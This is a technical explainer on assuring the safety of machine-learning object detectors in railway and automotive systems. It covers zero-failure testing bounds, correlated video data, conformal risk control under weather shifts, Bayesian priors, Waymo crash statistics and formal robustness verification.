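A student competition that Siemens Mobility held in 2021 shows how hard it can be to guarantee an error rate of even 10⁻³. Teams had to classify points as red or green, like signals, and show that their program mistook red for green at most once in 1,000 cases. The data were artificial and ideal, with independent, correctly labelled and perfectly separable points. None of the 32 submissions contained a theoretical argument that reached the target, and more than half of the programs did worse on new data than their teams had estimated. Many of the estimates used classical bounds in which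 the uncertainty shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as much data.

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) uses the same task to demonstrate a method for bounding the probability that a classifier misclassifies the next random point. The method can also bound the probability of the dangerous error, reading red as green, separately from that of the opposite error, which only delays the train.

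### Three billion hours

The calculation is almost the same for a target per hour. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of none in T hours is e^(−λT), and 95% confidence requires T to be at least 3/λ. A target of 10⁻⁹ per hour therefore takes about three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years of continuous operation. A thousand aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would need a thousand years to accumulate those hours. The same fleet could demonstrate 10⁻⁷ per hour in ten years and 10⁻⁵ in about five weeks.

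Butler and Finelli made this argument about life-critical software in 1993, and Kalra and Paddock applied it to driverless cars in 2016. Starting from a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet must drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) also argues that road testing cannot show statistically that a system meets extreme safety requirements.

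Retraining makes the problem worse. A retrained network is a different function, so the hours the old network completed count towards the new one only if engineers can argue that the new one is at least as safe.

Targets set per use are much easier to test. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) lists the limits for parts that a system uses infrequently, which range from 10⁻¹ failures per use at safety integrity level (SIL) 1 to 10⁻⁴ at SIL 4. By the table above, about 30,000 uses without a failure would be enough for the SIL 4 limit.

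Demonstrating the 1% failure probability that the safe.trAIn project considers appropriate for obstacle detection from a train takes only 299 encounters without a failure. But if a train meets a dangerous obstacle once in 10,000 hours, as in the earlier invented example, 299 encounters take about three million hours of operation. Engineers would have to place obstacles on a test track instead, and someone would then have to argue that these resemble real ones.

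### Video frames and independent units

All these numbers count independent units, which are pieces of data that a statistical test may treat as separate draws. A camera that takes ten pictures a second takes 299 pictures in half a minute. If each picture counted as a unit, filming one clearly visible signal for that long would be enough to claim a miss rate below 1%.

A trained network is deterministic, so running the detector on the same recording again adds no evidence, and the next frame of a video adds very little.

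Survey statisticians have a simple approximation for data that come in groups. If n images come from recordings with m images each, and r is the correlation between errors within a recording, the images are worth roughly

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) r)

independent ones. The larger French railway study had 3,414 images from 41 videos, or about 83 per video. It did not report r, so the table gives several possible values. The last column assumes that the detector made no errors at all.

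| Correlation r | Effective number of images | Lowest miss rate the data could support at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,414 | 0.09% |
| 0.01 | 1,873 | 0.16% |
| 0.1 | 370 | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 81 | 3.6% |
| 1 | 41 | 7.0% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between detections reduces the effective amount of independent data by almost nine tenths. The study's five-second gaps between detections lower this correlation but do not eliminate it.

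The right unit of independent data also depends on the claim. If a detector will run only on a line where engineers have already filmed many journeys, each journey may count as a unit. If the claim is about lines that nobody has filmed, the unit is the line, so even a thousand journeys on one line count as one unit.

Engineers can avoid estimating r by calibrating on whole recordings. For example, the loss for a recording could be the share of its signals that the detector misses in every image. CRC then needs the recordings to be exchangeable, but the images within each recording can be very similar. However, n is now the number of recordings, which is small. With 41 recordings, the risk level cannot go below 1/42, or 2.4%.

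### From misses per image to failures per hour

A miss rate per image leaves out how often the vehicle meets an object and whether the misses fall on the same object. A rate per hour depends on both:

failures per hour = encounters per hour × probability of losing the object for the whole encounter

Suppose a train passes 20 signals an hour, each visible in 100 images, and the detector misses the signal in 1% of those images. If it misses each signal in just one image, it still detects every signal in the other 99. But the miss rate is also 1% if the detector misses one signal in every hundred in all of its images and finds the rest every time, and then the train passes an undetected signal every five hours on average.

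How often a detector loses a signal also depends on how many signals the train passes. On a line with two signals an hour, the second detector would lose one every 50 hours. Only 2,000 of the camera's 36,000 images per hour contain a signal, so averaging over all images would lower the same detector's reported error rate from 1% to 0.06%.

Testing encounters directly is therefore better. In Pai's example, the warning system is allowed to overlook one "No Entry" sign in 5,000. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence takes 14,978 encounters without an overlooked sign. At two signs per flight, that is 7,489 flights, or about four months for an airline with 20 aircraft each making three flights a day.

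Such a test would be feasible for a function whose failure is only Minor, but it has two difficulties. The airline needs a map of every sign, because the recordings alone do not show which signs the detector missed. And if the aircraft keep returning to the same ten airports, they pass the same signs, so the number of independent units is far below 14,978.

### Samples that are not random

The formulas also assume that the test cases are a random sample of what the vehicle will meet. Goldman and Tsotsos argue that image datasets are almost never random samples. Dataset creators typically choose a list of classes, decide how many images they want of each, and then collect whatever is convenient, which statisticians call quota sampling.

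Goldman and Tsotsos use a formula from survey statistics for the expected squared error of an accuracy measured on such a sample:

MSE = E[ρ²] × (N − 1)/n × (1 − n/N) × σ²

Here N is the number of all possible images, n the number in the test set, and σ² the variance of the detector's accuracy from image to image. The important quantity is ρ, the correlation between whether an image is in the test set and whether the detector handles it correctly. In a random sample, only chance makes ρ differ from zero. If ρ is 0.1 and the test set contains half of all possible images, the measured accuracy is no more reliable than accuracy measured on 100 random images. They also cite a survey of 250,000 people, not chosen at random, that was only as reliable as a random sample of ten.

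From this they conclude that estimating accuracy to within 5 percentage points requires testing on at least half of all possible images. That conclusion is too strong because it assumes ρ stays at 0.1 however small the test set is. Their own upper bound on ρ limits the typical correlation to at most 0.001 for a test set containing one in a million of all possible images.

Their more general warning does hold. Suppose 20% of a vehicle's driving is at night but only 5% of the test images are, and the detector misses 10% of pedestrians at night and 1% by day. The test gives a miss rate of 1.45%, while the rate in operation is 2.8%. Collecting more images in the same way would make the 1.45% estimate more precise but bring it no closer to 2.8%.

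If engineers know the true share of night driving, they can correct the estimate by giving the night images more weight. Goldman and Tsotsos object that this requires reliable outside data on every condition that matters, and that weighting cannot account for a condition that had no chance of entering the dataset. Hardware engineers can also save time by exposing parts to heat or vibration until they fail. This works because engineers understand how the parts wear out. Nobody has a comparable theory of why a detector misses a particular pedestrian, so its failures under artificial stress cannot be converted into a failure rate on the road.

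Goldman and Tsotsos accept that some collections can stand in for random samples. For example, every X-ray image a hospital takes in a year can serve as a random sample for that hospital if the next year's images are similar. The railway equivalent would be a year of complete recordings from every train on one line. These recordings would support a claim about that line, but extending the claim to a neighbouring line would need a further assumption.

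### Required and measured error rates

Alecu, Bonnin and colleagues (2022), in *Can we reconcile safety objectives with machine learning performances?*, compared required and achieved performance in one railway example and one car industry example. They concluded that machine learning fell far short of the safety objectives. They also examined ways to reduce the error rate, including conformal prediction, monitoring, combining different models and using several successive images.

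Detectors have improved in the four years since that judgement, but the gap is still large. In tests that Taylor and colleagues published in 2026, YOLOv8x left 11% to 18% of the objects unmatched, even at a confidence threshold of 0.001. Those rates are at least 11 times a failure probability of 1% per encounter, and at least 550 times Pai's limit of one overlooked sign in 5,000.

These ratios exaggerate the gap in some respects. The objects include small and distant ones that a vehicle does not yet need to find, and a car sees most objects in many images before it reaches them. YOLOv8x is a general-purpose network, while a manufacturer would train its own for the task. But a confidence threshold of 0.001 would cause too many false alarms to be usable in traffic, and raising it would push the miss rate above 11% to 18%.

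A fair comparison would need the share of relevant objects that a detector misses throughout an encounter, measured on independent encounters. Published studies of detectors rarely report this figure. According to slides from safe.trAIn (2025), the standards contain no generally accepted method for showing that AI fulfils a SIL, and it is an open question whether the usual machine-learning metrics count as evidence, and for what.

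### Adding what engineers already know

The zero-failure bound ignores everything engineers know before the test. Bayesian inference includes this knowledge as a prior distribution, which expresses how plausible each failure rate is, and then updates it with the test results. But nobody can justify the prior's exact shape, and a convenient shape can make a short test look conclusive.

Conservative Bayesian inference reduces this problem. Engineers make only a limited statement about the prior, such as "We are 90% confident that the failure rate is at most 10⁻⁹ per hour." The calculation then uses the least favourable prior consistent with that statement.

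Suppose they want to be 95% confident that the rate is at most p = 10⁻⁸ per hour. Let θ be their prior confidence that it is at most ε = 10⁻⁹. The least favourable prior puts the whole of θ at exactly 10⁻⁹ and the rest just above 10⁻⁸, the unacceptable rate that a test is least likely to expose. After T hours without a failure, their confidence is at least

θe^(−εT) / (θe^(−εT) + (1 − θ)e^(−pT))

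Solving for T gives the hours they need:

| Prior confidence θ in 10⁻⁹ per hour | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence in 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|
| 50% | 327 million |
| 80% | 173 million |
| 90% | 83 million |
| 94% | 21 million |
| 95% | 0 |

The zero-failure bound requires 300 million hours of testing, and a prior confidence of 50% does not reduce that. A prior confidence of 90% makes the test 3.6 times shorter. At 95%, the engineers need no test because they already have the required confidence in the claim.

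This answers the argument that testing can never be enough, because testing rarely has to support the whole claim by itself. But the claim then depends mostly on the prior, and the fleet of a thousand aircraft would still need 28 years to fly 83 million hours. For conventional software, a disciplined development process and a formal proof can support the belief that a program contains no dangerous errors. For a detector with a known miss rate of several percent per image, a prior belief in 10⁻⁹ failures per hour would have to be based almost entirely on other parts of the system, such as other sensors and independent checks.

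If a fleet has driven 50 million hours with an earlier version of the network without a dangerous failure, those hours can also support the prior, provided engineers can show that the new version is no worse. This is difficult to show because dangerous failures are so rare that a comparison on test images hardly ever includes one.

### What a robotaxi fleet adds

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, now has about as much driving experience as Kalra and Paddock's calculation requires. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, reports that Waymo's cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had. The difference was larger for pedestrians and cyclists. The company puts the relative reduction at 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by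 82%* (2026).

The two figures imply about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026. A count of 185 varies by chance by about 15% in either direction, far too little to explain the difference. The choice of human benchmark is a larger source of uncertainty. Hughes (2026) notes in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* that crash data for autonomous vehicles are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers.

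According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), an independent study by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) also found a lower crash rate for Waymo, with 1.28 crashes per million miles compared with 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles.

Waymo's record is good evidence that the whole driving system has fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the roads where it operates, but much weaker evidence about rarer events. At an assumed average speed of 15 mph, 271 million miles take about 18 million hours. Even if a certain kind of dangerous failure had never occurred in that time, the record would only show that its rate is below 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, 17 times the strictest limit for random hardware failures in cars. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* mentions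 proposals that self-driving cars should be a hundred times safer than human drivers. Demonstrating that for deaths would take at least 27.5 billion miles, about a hundred times Waymo's total.

The crash figures are weak evidence of how well Waymo's detectors work. A missed pedestrian leads to a crash only if the pedestrian is in the car's path, the other sensors and later images do not correct the error, and the pedestrian does not step aside. The crash rate can therefore be low even if the miss rate per image is high. The figures also cover several years of driving, during which Waymo changed its software, so they do not describe any one network.

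Crash statistics omit some failures. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026 after repeated incidents in construction zones. Several cars had entered a closed area, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit, so these incidents would not change the 82%. They also do not show whether the detectors missed the cones or the planning software chose the wrong route after the cones were detected.

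Waymo's own recordings could support a much more specific claim. Engineers could count how often, in a random sample of encounters, the camera detector lost an object that the LiDAR or a later image showed clearly. If they found no such loss in 30,000 independent encounters, they could claim a rate below 10⁻⁴ per encounter. The count would not include objects that all the sensors missed.

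## What happens when operating conditions differ from the calibration data

The statistical guarantees for box margins and missed objects apply to images from the same distribution as the calibration images. When the weather, the light or the route changes, the vehicle's images no longer come from that distribution.

Published experiments often don't reveal this problem because researchers shuffle their data before splitting it. In *Conformal Risk Control*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) pooled images of gut polyps from five datasets, calibrated on 1,000 of them and tested on the other 781. Over 1,000 random splits, their program missed an average of 9.87% of each polyp's area, just within the limit of 10%. Shuffling put images from every dataset in both the calibration and test sets, so the result confirms the formula but does not show what would happen at a hospital that contributed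 no images.

### An average that hides fog

Suppose 95% of the calibration images show clear weather and 5% show fog. The table gives invented miss rates for one detector, averaged over images.

| Confidence threshold | Missed in clear weather | Missed in fog | Average with 5% fog | Average with 30% fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 8% | 48% | 10% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 4% | 24% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.05 | 2% | 10% | 2.4% | 4.4% |

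Conformal risk control (CRC) sets the threshold at 0.4 when given a 10% limit on the average miss rate and a large calibration set. The guarantee holds even though the detector misses almost half of the objects in fog, because fog is so rare that it adds only 2.4 percentage points to the average.

In a month with 30% fog, the average miss rate doubles to 20%. The guarantee no longer applies, because the new images are not exchangeable with the calibration images. The detector has not changed, and its miss rate in fog was already 48%.

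A new camera or a dirty windscreen can change the miss rates themselves, both in clear weather and in fog. Knowing the new share of fog is then not enough to calculate the new average miss rate.

### Why no method can guarantee every single image

A train operator would prefer a guarantee for the image the camera has just taken. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains that this is impossible without further assumptions. A camera almost never takes exactly the same image twice, so the calibration data contain no direct evidence about the new one. Similar images are informative only if the detector's errors change gradually between them. Conformal methods do not assume this, so they cannot rule out a sudden failure on the new image.

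Barber and colleagues cite proofs from 2012 and 2014 that any method with such a guarantee for every possible distribution must produce prediction intervals of infinite average length. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) describes this result as restricting such methods to trivial prediction sets. For a railway signal, a trivial prediction would be a box around the whole image.

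A more modest aim is to keep the miss rate at or below α in every group of images that makes up at least a share δ of the total. Barber and colleagues show that lowering the overall limit from α to α × δ achieves this. If 5% of images show fog and the miss rate in fog must not exceed 10%, the overall limit becomes 0.5%. Even if every miss occurred in fog, the miss rate there would be at most 0.5% / 5% = 10%.

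Few detectors could meet such a limit. YOLOv8x, for example, left at least 11% of objects unmatched in the tests by Taylor and colleagues. Barber and colleagues also prove that a method cannot protect all groups of a given size and still produce much smaller prediction sets than this simple rule does. Engineers must therefore decide in advance which groups matter.

### A separate threshold for each condition

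Once engineers have named the conditions, they can calibrate a threshold for each. In the invented example, the detector would use a threshold of 0.05 in fog and 0.4 or slightly more in clear weather. Each condition needs enough calibration data of its own, and the vehicle must detect which condition applies.

Taylor and colleagues tested this approach with YOLOv8x and a limit of 20% on missed objects. They used 889 photographs from DAWN, a collection of real traffic images in fog, rain, sand and snow, and 8,090 images from BDD100K, which they grouped by weather and time of day. They repeatedly split the images for each condition into calibration and test halves, keeping near-duplicates in the same half.

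| Test images | Missed with a shared threshold | Missed with separate thresholds | False alarms per image with separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAWN, fog | 25.1% (one threshold for all weather) | 18.8–19.4% across all four weather types | 1.6–6.2 across all four weather types |
| BDD100K, night | 28–36% (threshold from clear days) | within the 20% limit | 43–117 |

The shared threshold exceeded the limit in fog in 98% of 200 random splits, so the failure was not due to a single unlucky split. With separate thresholds, the miss rates were slightly below 20% because CRC allows an average loss of only 19.4% on 128 fog images.

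The results at night show that a guarantee can be of little practical use, because a vehicle cannot brake for 117 false alarms in one image. Separate thresholds change the balance between misses and false alarms, but they do not make the detector better at telling a pedestrian from a shadow. When Taylor and colleagues assigned a fixed penalty to each type of error, using a separate threshold for each weather type changed the total penalty by only −2% to +3%.

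The vehicle must also recognise the weather, but the team could not reliably distinguish fog from other conditions in camera images. If the vehicle classifies fog as clear weather, it uses the wrong threshold and the guarantee for fog no longer applies.

Engineers can avoid this by using one threshold that meets the limit in every condition. With a threshold of 0.05 in all weather, the invented detector misses 2% in clear weather and 10% in fog, so its average cannot exceed 10% whatever the share of fog. However, it also raises more false alarms on clear days.

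Conditions can also overlap. *Automatically Adaptive Conformal Risk Control* (2024) lets the setting vary with the features of an image and controls the average loss in several overlapping groups at once. It could provide guarantees for fog and for night, but foggy nights would have their own guarantee only if they were defined as a separate group. Taylor and colleagues note that nobody has yet applied this method to a detector's confidence threshold in bad weather.

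### Reweighting the calibration images

If the share of fog changes, engineers can keep the old calibration images and give the foggy ones more weight. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, weight each calibration example by the density ratio:

w(x) = frequency of x in operation / frequency of x in the calibration data

When fog rises from 5% to 30%, each fog image gets a weight of 30/5 = 6 and each clear image a weight of 70/95 = 0.74. The share of the total weight that belongs to calibration image i is

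pᵢ = w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x_new))

To calculate a box margin, engineers sort the calibration scores and add up these shares until they reach 1 − α. For a confidence threshold, they use the weighted average of the losses. In the invented example, this gives a threshold of 0.2, which brings the average miss rate back to 10%, but the detector still misses 24% in fog. Reweighting corrects the average for a new mix of conditions but does not guarantee that rate in any single condition.

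#### Finding the weights

It is difficult to calculate the density ratio directly for images because each image consists of millions of numbers. Tibshirani and colleagues suggest training a classifier to distinguish calibration data from operational data. If the classifier gives an image probability p of coming from operation, the image's weight is proportional to p / (1 − p). This requires recordings from operation, but they don't have to be labeled.

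Researchers tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, each described by five numbers. A simulated change in conditions reduced the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction from about 90% to 82.2%. The correct weights raised it to 90.8%, and estimated weights raised it to 91.0%. These results are encouraging, but five numbers are much easier to model than a camera image. One of the classifiers used to estimate the weights sometimes assigned a probability of 1 that an example came from operation. This would have given an infinite weight, so the researchers had to limit its probabilities.

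Engineers can instead calculate the weights from weather records, as in the fog example. They must then assume that fog images in operation resemble those in the calibration data. If the calibration fog was light and the train runs through dense fog, the weights will be wrong.

The conditions in operation must also occur in the calibration data, a requirement that *KMM-CP* (2026) sets out formally.

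#### The cost of large weights

Weighting makes the result depend on fewer images. A common estimate of the effective sample size is

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

With 950 clear images and 50 fog images, the weights above reduce the effective sample size from 1,000 to 432. Bounds that depend on the largest weight can be much more pessimistic. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which a rare group has a density ratio of 21, so such bounds reduce the effective size of the calibration set by a factor of 21. In the fog example, they would reduce it from 1,000 images to 167.

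In extreme cases the method gives no useful answer. If only one of the 1,000 calibration images showed fog, its weight would be 300. A new fog image would have the same weight and make up 300/1,300 = 23% of the total weight. Since the method assumes the worst for the new image, no finite margin could meet a limit of 10%.

*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) extends weighting to other losses and notes that cutting off large weights makes the estimate steadier but generally biases it. In transport, the largest weights would often belong to the rare conditions that matter most, so cutting off these weights could make the estimated risk too low.

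### A penalty for unknown changes

When engineers know neither the new condition nor its frequency, they can add a penalty to the bound for the difference between old and new data. The usual measure of this difference is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If the frequency of fog rises from 5% to 30% and nothing else changes, the distance is 0.25.

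Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, derived such a penalty for coverage guarantees. Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, extended it to other losses:

E[loss of the new image] ≤ α + (B − A) Σᵢ w̃ᵢ d(Z, Zⁱ)

The loss lies between A and B. The weight of calibration image i, as a share of the total weight, is w̃ᵢ. Z is the sequence of calibration images followed by the new image, and Zⁱ is the same sequence with image i and the new image swapped. The distance d measures how much the swap changes the distribution. When the data are exchangeable, d is zero and the bound reduces to the ordinary CRC guarantee.

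For independent images, d is at most twice the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, minus the square of that distance. In the fog example, this is 2 × 0.25 − 0.25² ≈ 0.44, so with equal weights the formula allows a loss of up to 54%. A more direct argument gives a limit of 35%, because the average of a loss between 0 and 1 can rise by at most the total variation distance. The actual loss in the example is 20%.

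Such penalties make strict targets practically unattainable. With a limit of 0.1%, a change that affects one image in a hundred could add one percentage point, ten times the limit.

#### Giving recent data more weight

The penalty shrinks if the calibration images most similar to the new one have the largest weights. Engineers must choose these weights before they see the data. If conditions change gradually, engineers can reduce the weight by 1% for each step back in time.

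Farinhas and colleagues tried this on an artificial series of 2,000 examples with two abrupt changes. According to a summary by Taylor and colleagues, the limit was 20%, and ordinary CRC missed 24.6% of the labels while the weighted version missed 19.6%. But weights that fall by 1% per step add up to at most 99, however long the series, so the calculation can never support a limit below 1%.

This remedy also requires a steady supply of labelled data. A car that enters a fog bank has no labelled images of that fog, and its most recent labelled images come from clear weather.

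Farinhas and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the penalty is usually unknown. Barber and colleagues show that it can be smaller if engineers compare the detector's errors instead of the images. For example, a new windscreen tint may change every pixel but leave the box errors unchanged, in which case the penalty is zero. But measuring those errors requires labelled images taken through the new windscreen, and with enough of them engineers could recalibrate instead.

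### Testing a threshold under new conditions

If labelled data from the new condition exist, engineers can also test whether the old threshold still works there. This fits ISO 21448, which requires manufacturers to evaluate conditions that can trigger hazardous behaviour. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) developed such a test for cars detected by LiDAR.

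One method uses ensembles of four PointPillars networks, which locate objects in LiDAR data. A detection counts only if at least three of the four networks produce a box for the object. Its spatial uncertainty is one minus the average overlap between the networks' boxes, measured as intersection over union (IoU), and its existence uncertainty is one minus the networks' average confidence. The method rejects detections whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold.

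The target limits the share of wrong detections among those the program accepts in a frame, averaged over frames. It therefore covers false alarms and badly placed boxes, but not missed cars. Patel and Jung chose each threshold with Learn then Test under one condition, then applied it unchanged under another and calculated a 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong detections. The test has three possible results:

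- The target is applicable if the whole interval is at or below the limit.
- The target is not applicable if the whole interval is above the limit.
- The result is not determined if the interval extends from below the limit to above it.

If the data are independent, the probability of wrongly declaring a target applicable is at most 2.5%, and the same holds for wrongly declaring it not applicable.

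#### What the recordings could show

Patel and Jung transferred thresholds in both directions between near and far cars, between clear weather and rain, and between two driving datasets, KITTI and nuScenes. Switching datasets also meant switching to a different trained detector. They obtained 240 results using several limits, both uncertainty measures and five random splits of the data.

Counting every frame as independent gave a definite verdict, either "applicable" or "not applicable", for 168 of the 240 results, but counting whole recorded sequences gave one for only five. All five came from nuScenes and showed that a threshold met the loosest limit, 10%. Counting sequences is appropriate because frames from one sequence show the same cars and weather.

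The validation sets contain only 150 nuScenes sequences, 24 of them recorded in daytime rain, and 45 KITTI sequences. For each condition, the zero-failure bound for a 1% limit requires 299 independent sequences to choose a threshold and another 368 to test it. Two of the best-known datasets in the field are therefore too small to show whether a detector that meets a 1% limit in clear weather also meets it in rain.

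The results for frames can still indicate where problems are likely. At the 1% limit, one threshold calibrated on nuScenes failed on KITTI in all five divisions, and some thresholds failed when the distance changed. Thresholds calibrated in clear weather and applied in rain failed only at looser limits.

Even the successes at 1% were of little practical use, because the transferred thresholds kept at most 29% of the correct detections. Thresholds chosen directly in the new condition typically kept at most 33%, so the change in conditions was not the main cause of this loss. On nuScenes, where Patel and Jung had trained the networks for only about half the usual time, the ensemble failed to match 60% of the labelled cars even before this rejection step.

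A frame with no accepted detections counts as having no wrong ones, so a program that rejects every detection meets the target. Patel and Jung therefore call for a second target to limit missed objects.

#### Why a good ranking can hide the failure

Researchers often judge an uncertainty measure by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong detection has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. A value of 1 means the measure separates wrong detections from correct ones perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance.

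The table shows how AUROC and the share of wrong detections before any rejection changed in four transfers. In each transfer, the threshold failed at one or more limits when frames were the unit.

| Change | AUROC | Wrong detections before rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | 0.915 → 0.845 | 34% → 76% |
| Near to far, nuScenes | 0.729 → 0.655 | 19% → 51% |
| Clear weather to rain, nuScenes | 0.844 → 0.856 | 33% → 42% |
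| nuScenes to KITTI | 0.749 → 0.905 | 35% → 55% |

AUROC fell only when the distance changed. In rain it rose slightly, yet the average share of wrong detections among the accepted ones increased from 9% to 17%. One reason is that AUROC does not depend on how many detections are wrong. Suppose a threshold accepts 60% of the correct detections and 16% of the wrong ones in any weather. If 33% of all detections are wrong, then 12% of the accepted ones are wrong. If 42% of all detections are wrong, then 16% of the accepted ones are, although the ranking is equally good.

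The average error rate per frame also depends on how errors are spread over frames. If one frame has nine correct detections and one wrong one, and another has only a single wrong detection, 2 of the 11 detections (18%) are wrong, but the average over the two frames is 55%. In the rain data, the average over frames rose more than the share of wrong detections among all accepted detections, so the wrong detections must have been distributed differently over frames. The rain recordings also came from different places with different traffic, so rain may not be the only cause.

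Spatial uncertainty values were lower overall on KITTI than on nuScenes, with medians of 0.12 and 0.23 for correct detections. A threshold set on nuScenes was therefore too lenient on KITTI, where it accepted about 25% of the wrong detections, compared with 8% on nuScenes. AUROC cannot show such a shift because it depends only on the order of the values.

### Weighting evidence by how often situations occur

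To get enough sequences for each condition, engineers may have to record rain or fog more often than vehicles normally encounter them. The average over all recordings then no longer represents ordinary operation. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) keeps separate evidence for each situation and combines it according to how often each situation occurs.

The method divides the operational design domain (ODD) into situations such as "rain at night". For each situation, it counts successes and failures and calculates a Bayesian estimate of the success rate, which starts at 50% and changes as evidence accumulates. If the vehicle estimates an 80% probability of rain, missing a person counts as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 of a failure in dry weather.

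Herd and colleagues applied the method to a YOLOv12 detector and the people in the BDD100K validation images:

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% |

The overall figure looks precise because it is based on almost 25,000 people, but only 22 of them appeared in fog at dawn or dusk. If those 22 were independent, recall in those conditions could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 44%.

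Weighting the situations by their frequency in the same dataset gives 65.3% again, but with about 21 times as much uncertainty by the method's own measure. This is because the combined estimate retains the uncertainty about rare situations and about how often they occur. To describe a particular vehicle fleet, engineers would have to use the frequencies on its routes instead.

With very little data, the estimate depends mainly on its starting value. The dataset contained one truck in fog at night, which the detector missed, and CUBICS estimated recall in those conditions at 33%. Herd and colleagues consider this more sensible than concluding 0% from one case. But because the 33% comes mainly from the starting value, the situation should count as untested in a safety argument.

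Wrong weather labels are also a problem. When Herd and colleagues deliberately labelled some of the evidence from clear days as fog, the estimate for fog became too optimistic. Even a small amount of mislabelled evidence had a visible effect, because there was so little real evidence from fog to outweigh it.

Adding situations makes the estimates more specific but leaves less data for each. Ten features with two values each, such as wet or dry road, produce 1,024 combinations. Showing a failure rate below 1% in every combination would take at least 306,176 independent cases without a failure. Broader situations need less data but can hide failures in specific cases, such as people in dark clothing at night. The method also assumes that the list of situations is complete, so the estimate does not account for conditions that nobody thought of.

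## Proving that a detection survives small changes to an image

Formal verification is one way to compute a robustness certificate, which is a proof that a detector's output for one image stays acceptable under every change in a stated set. Unlike a statistical guarantee, the proof does not depend on any assumption about how often fog or darkness occurs.

Testing cannot replace such a proof because there are too many possible changes to test. A colour image of 256 × 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. If each number may be slightly higher or lower, there are 2¹⁹⁶⁶⁰⁸ possible images even counting only those in which every number takes its highest or lowest allowed value.

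### How bounds pass through a network

Engineers first define the permitted changes, most commonly by letting each pixel value change by at most ε, independently of the others. They also specify a property that the output must keep, such as a confidence score above 0.3. A program called a solver then calculates, layer by layer, how much each neuron's value can change, until it has bounds on the output.

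A neuron adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a fixed weight. In the most common type, it then replaces a negative sum with zero. An invented network with two such neurons shows the calculation. Its only input, x, is a change in brightness between −1 (darkest) and 1 (brightest):

u = max(0, x)

v = max(0, x − 0.5)

score = 0.5 + u − v

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, keeps only the lowest and highest value of each neuron. Here u lies between 0 and 1 and v between 0 and 0.5, so the score is at least 0.5 + 0 − 0.5 = 0. This bound is too low to prove that the score stays above 0.3, because it combines the lowest u, which requires a dark image, with the highest v, which occurs only in the brightest one.

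Linear bounds also record how each neuron depends on the input. For every x between −1 and 1, u is at least 0.25x and v is at most 0.25x + 0.25. The score is therefore at least 0.5 + 0.25x − (0.25x + 0.25) = 0.25, which is closer but still too low.

Branching closes the gap. The solver splits the range at x = 0 and calculates new bounds for each half:

- In the dark half, u and v are both zero, so the score is exactly 0.5.
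- In the bright half, u equals x and v is at most 0.5x, so the score is at least 0.5 + 0.5x and never falls below 0.5.

A solver can prove the property by checking each case separately. But in a real network, every neuron that can be either zero or positive may double the number of cases, so 30 such neurons can give about a billion. Solvers therefore branch into separate cases only where the linear bounds are too loose. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) observe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the best solvers have converged on this combination of linear bounds and branching, run on graphics processors.

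### Verified, falsified and timeout

VNN-COMP has compared solvers every year since 2020. Each task, called an instance, consists of a network, a set of permitted inputs, a property and a time limit. There are three main results:

- Verified: the solver has proved that no permitted change violates the property.
- Falsified: the solver has found a permitted change that violates it. Anyone can check this counterexample by running the network on the changed image.
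- Timeout: the solver has run out of time, and the property may be true or false.

A complete solver always reaches one of the first two results if given enough time. An incomplete solver may stop with "unknown" because its bounds are too loose. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* that incomplete solvers can handle large vision networks, while exact formulations work only for small ones. Branching on top of fast bounds is a compromise between the two.

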